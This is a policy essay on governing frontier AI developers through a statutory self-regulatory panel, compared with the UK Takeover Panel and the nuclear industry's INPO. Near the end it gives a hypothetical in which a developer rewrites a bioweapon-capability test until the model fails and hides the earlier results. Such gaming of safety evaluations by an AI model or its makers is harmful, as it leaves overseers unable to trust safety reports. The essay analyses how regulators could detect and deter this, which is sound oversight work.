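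Insurers are more independent, but AI developers can operate without them. If the law required insurance, an insurer could shut down a developer by withdrawing its cover. Thomas doubts that insurers could judge the risk well, because insurers of computer systems have struggled with data that is secret, hard to interpret and soon out of date. Insurers also struggle to cover catastrophes. Private insurers offer American nuclear plants policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft.

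Governments can refuse to buy from a developer, but a defence ministry that depends on a model will be reluctant to give it up. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted a shift in the industry towards military use.

Other regulators could forbid banks or hospitals from using a model the panel had rejected. The simplest way to reach business customers would be through the cloud marketplaces where many of them buy AI. Lichtenberg reports that these marketplaces produced about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. An order to Amazon, Google and Microsoft would affect thousands of customers at once. It would not affect people who subscribe directly, and Google would again be enforcing an order against a competitor or against itself.

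### Why nobody wants to stop first

AI developers say they cannot slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 that blamed "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

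Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to hold back a new model for a month of extra tests. If only one waits, it loses $2 billion of business to the other. Each therefore gains $2 billion by releasing, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that both waited. If the panel catches half of all breaches, a fine has to exceed $4 billion to change this, because a developer expects to pay it only half the time. Making the developer withdraw the model is simpler, since it removes most of the gain.

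Besides the threat of punishment, each developer needs a way to know what its rivals are doing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises an economic model of two firms whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently wipe out both firms' profits. If they can monitor each other precisely enough, both eventually stop. But each would prefer to stop second, because the first to stop risks its rival continuing. A panel could order both to stop at the same time, check that they did, and tell each firm what it found. Real developers would be harder to coordinate because there are more than two and they disagree about the size of the risk.

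Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when a voluntary scheme has no outside pressure behind it, firms that pay for precautions have higher costs, and cheaper rivals eventually drive them out of the market. The most obvious remedy is the threat of regulation. Research summarised in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* found that effective schemes need a direct way to punish members.

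The least careful developers have the least reason to join. The Future of Life Institute gave failing safety grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. In April 2026, according to Thomas, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum. But its owner, SpaceX, later signed the White House accord.

### What the nuclear industry had

American nuclear companies built a self-regulator that is stricter than most. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By about 2010, teams of around 20 inspectors, some on loan from other nuclear companies, were visiting every site every two years. Once a year INPO's president met the companies' chief executives in private and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant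 had done badly had to explain why to the others.

INPO showed its influence at the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, where its inspectors had reported workers asleep on duty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, shut the plant in 1987. INPO then criticised the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, called the nuclear industry's self-regulation a surprising success. His title refers to the companies' belief that a serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. The law also makes them share some of the cost. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, private insurance covers the first $500 million of damage to the public, and all reactor owners then split the excess, up to about $158 million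 per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme in July 2025, the pool was about $15 billion. If an accident did $2 billion of damage, the owners would pay $1.5 billion between them, or nearly $16 million per reactor.

Jack Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that this "suicide pact" produced INPO, because the companies realised after Three Mile Island that they were insuring each other. That is probably only part of the explanation. The other companies did not have to contribute, since private insurers had $140 million available for Three Mile Island and the claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million. The companies also feared stricter regulation and the loss of public support for nuclear power. Insurance does help keep companies in INPO today, since a plant outside it would find cover very hard to get.

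James Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO, attributed its success to committed chief executives, a sole focus on nuclear safety, industry support, accountability and independence. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* adds that INPO deals with workers, managers and senior executives, so a plant manager cannot easily keep bad news from superiors.

But its record has serious gaps. In autumn 2001, the public regulator's inspectors suspected corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an order to shut it. Senior officials held off, partly to spare the owner the cost, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. The following February, workers found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel reactor vessel. Lochbaum (2008), a critic of the regulator, pointed out that INPO's standards were higher than the government's, so INPO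 should have acted before any plant fell below the legal minimum. He named seven other plants as evidence that it had "failed repeatedly". He still thought plants in general were performing better than before and gave the industry part of the credit.

AI developers have weaker reasons to police each other than nuclear companies had in 1979. Those companies mostly sold electricity in separate areas, so one company's shutdown rarely won customers for another. If Anthropic had to withdraw a model, OpenAI might gain its customers the same day. Legislators could create a shared accident fund for AI, but it would have to be enormous to give developers a strong reason to police each other. Five developers sharing $15 billion would owe $3 billion each, or 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value when its shares went on sale. Thomas also warns that developers who share liability would have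 to bargain privately over each other's safety, without the public taking part.

INPO also has a public regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the two still work together closely. They jointly prepared the Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The Commission can close a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom. An AI panel modelled on INPO would lack that power without a similar regulator behind it.

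### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of a domestic panel

Some developers would be outside any national panel's reach. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and on 4 November published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above its predecessor's 33 per cent. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

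A British or American panel could not have told Moonshot to remove more, inspected its training records or delayed the release. It could not recall the weights now, but it could stop domestic companies from selling access to the model. Thomas would forbid cloud providers and other businesses from offering a foreign model unless his self-regulatory body had certified it. For open-weight models, the government supervisor would keep a register of those that had passed publicly funded tests. Any business that used one would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not altered the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

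This would cover most companies, which want to stay within the law and often rent their computers. Thomas thinks business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. But criminals who want help with hacking would ignore a register, so a domestic panel would have the least effect on the people most likely to misuse an open model.

Most frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would be foreign to a British panel. The panel could keep their models off the British market, but developers willing to lose that market could still train and release them elsewhere. Section 950 of the Companies Act 2006 requires the Takeover Panel to cooperate with similar public bodies abroad, and an AI panel would need such cooperation far more. Thomas's long-term answer, taken from Google, is for each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. That would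 work only between governments that trusted each other's tests.

Domestic developers can object that strict rules would help Moonshot at their expense. The objection is strongest when a foreign model that can do the same harm is already free to download, because holding back the domestic model then costs its developer money and protects few people. It is much weaker when the domestic model can do something dangerous that no open model can.

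### The powers a statute would need

Compulsory membership is the only power in Thomas's design that the Companies Act does not need, because nobody joins the Takeover Panel. The Act lets the Panel make rules that bind anyone who takes part in a takeover. An AI statute could likewise bind anyone who trains or releases a model above a set threshold, so a developer could not escape the rules by failing to register. The statute would need a membership rule like FINRA's only to decide who pays for the panel and who votes on its board.

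The Takeover Panel's power to demand documents is a good start for giving an AI panel access to information. Section 947 also lets the Takeover Panel authorise someone else to use that power. An AI panel could authorise METR's staff in the same way, and the developer could not then limit them to topics it had approved. Documents are not enough to judge a model, so the statute would also have to let the panel test models, including those a developer uses only in-house, and enter the places where they run. Developers should also have to report incidents without being asked.

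Section 953 offers a model for punishing false reports. A bidder commits a crime if its offer document breaks certain rules and the bidder knew this, or was reckless about it, and failed to take all reasonable steps to comply. The penalty is a fine, and directors can sometimes be liable too. An AI statute could require a named executive to sign each safety report and make that person liable on similar terms, with a heavier penalty than a fine.

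The statute could let an AI panel order interim halts, copying the Takeover Panel's power under section 946 to stop conduct that it is still examining. The AI panel could then delay a release or suspend an internal test before it had decided who was right. The halt should expire after, say, 14 days unless the panel renewed it with reasons, and it should stay in force during an appeal. In the United States, a public agency would probably have to confirm the halt, because the law limits the delegation of power to private bodies.

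Court enforcement could follow section 955, which lets a judge act when there is a "reasonable likelihood" that someone will break a rule. The panel could then go to court before a dangerous release. Speed is a bigger problem, because the first order in Dave King's case took about eight months. An AI statute should require a hearing within a day or two and let the judge bind cloud providers as well as the developer.

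Legislators should be selective in copying the Act's protections from lawsuits. AI panel members would need the immunity that section 961 gives members of the Takeover Panel, since a trillion-dollar company could easily ruin them with a lawsuit. But copying section 956, which bars claims for damages based only on a breach of the Code, could leave the victims of a careless developer without a remedy. Section 955, which lets only the Panel seek an injunction, is more useful because it would stop developers from using the rules to delay each other's releases. However, it would also mean that nobody else could seek an injunction if the panel did nothing.

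A public agency would therefore need the power to act in the panel's place. The Companies Act provides no model for this, since no minister or regulator can take over from the Takeover Panel. The supervisor Thomas proposes is a better guide because it could write a rule itself if the industry body did not produce an adequate one in time. It would be stronger than the federal energy regulator, which can order the body that sets electricity-grid standards to propose a standard on a particular subject but cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The supervisor could also punish developers directly, so a panel's reluctance to punish its members would not protect them.

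The Act's power to order compensation is much less useful for frontier AI. An order is worth little against someone who is bankrupt, as MWB's shareholders found, and no sum would undo an epidemic. Developers may also give too little weight to a disaster that would bankrupt them anyway. Compensation would still suit smaller losses, such as the cost of repairing computers after AI agents break into them.

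### What makes a backstop credible

Publishers could ignore section 40 because it needed a minister's order to take effect, and no minister made one. The officials who held back the Davis-Besse order had the power to issue it, but they had to choose to impose a known cost on the owner for an uncertain benefit. A credible backstop should leave as little as possible to such decisions. That requires a fixed trigger, a deadline, and a default rule that is already law.

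For example, a statute could give the panel until 1 July to issue rules on testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the panel missed that deadline, no developer could release a new frontier model from 2 July without the public agency's approval. Developers would therefore have a reason to help the panel finish on time. They could still lobby against this default, but would have to persuade a majority of legislators to repeal it, whereas section 40's opponents only needed to persuade ministers to do nothing.

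The default when the agency misses a deadline also has to favour caution. Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer could then release the model, so as Khan notes, the safeguard would be only as strong as the agency's staffing. The developer would also have a reason to answer the evaluators' questions slowly. If a missed deadline blocked the release instead, the developer would want to answer quickly, but an understaffed agency could hold up a harmless model for months. A provisional release to vetted customers would be a reasonable compromise, unless the panel had already found a serious danger.

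*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes tying triggers to a model's abilities. For instance, a model that could do all the work of a junior AI researcher could not go on sale unless the developer had reduced the risk to a set level. If a developer expected its next model to automate all of AI research, it would have to stop development until it had adequate safeguards. Setting these consequences in advance is better than promising to pause "if necessary". But someone still has to judge whether a model has reached the threshold, and the developer has most of the evidence. Missed deadlines and refusals to hand over documents make better triggers for the backstop because nobody needs to test a model to establish them.

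Fixed rules also go out of date, so the agency should be able to tighten a trigger quickly but relax one only after publishing its reasons. The default rule need only be safe and less attractive to developers than a sensible rule from their own panel.

### A developer that lies and one that refuses

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. It rewrites the test until the model fails, then reports only the last result. When the panel asks for all the test records, the developer leaves out the first ones.

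The Takeover Panel caught King in a similar position because his broker had kept the emails. Cloud providers could supply similar evidence if the law made them keep records of the computing power each developer used. Those records might show that a developer ran 40 tests and reported one, though not what the tests found. Google has no outside cloud provider to keep such records, so the panel would need inspectors inside the company. An employee might also come forward, especially if the law protected her job and made the executive who signed the report liable to prosecution. If only a few people knew about the first result and the model behaved well in the panel's own tests, the panel would probably learn the truth only after someone had used the model to do harm.

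Open refusal is easier to deal with. If the panel imposed a halt on Monday and the developer announced that it would release the model on Friday anyway, the panel could use the powers described above to obtain a court order by Wednesday. The order would bind the developer, its executives and its cloud providers. A large developer with staff and customers in the country would probably obey, as Anthropic did when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5.

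A court order would come too late if the developer had already put the weights online. The statute should therefore forbid anyone to publish a frontier model's weights without the panel's prior approval, so that a developer could not lawfully release them before the court acted. An executive could still break the law, and the panel could then only punish them.

A developer could also resist a halt without openly defying the panel, by asking the government to overrule it. The developer might argue that the halt would help China, eliminate jobs or deprive the armed forces of a model they needed, and some of this might be true. No Takeover Panel case has involved a company with as much political influence as the largest AI developers now have. The statute could require ministers to publish any instruction to lift a halt and their reasons for it, but it could not stop a government with a legislative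 majority from changing the law.
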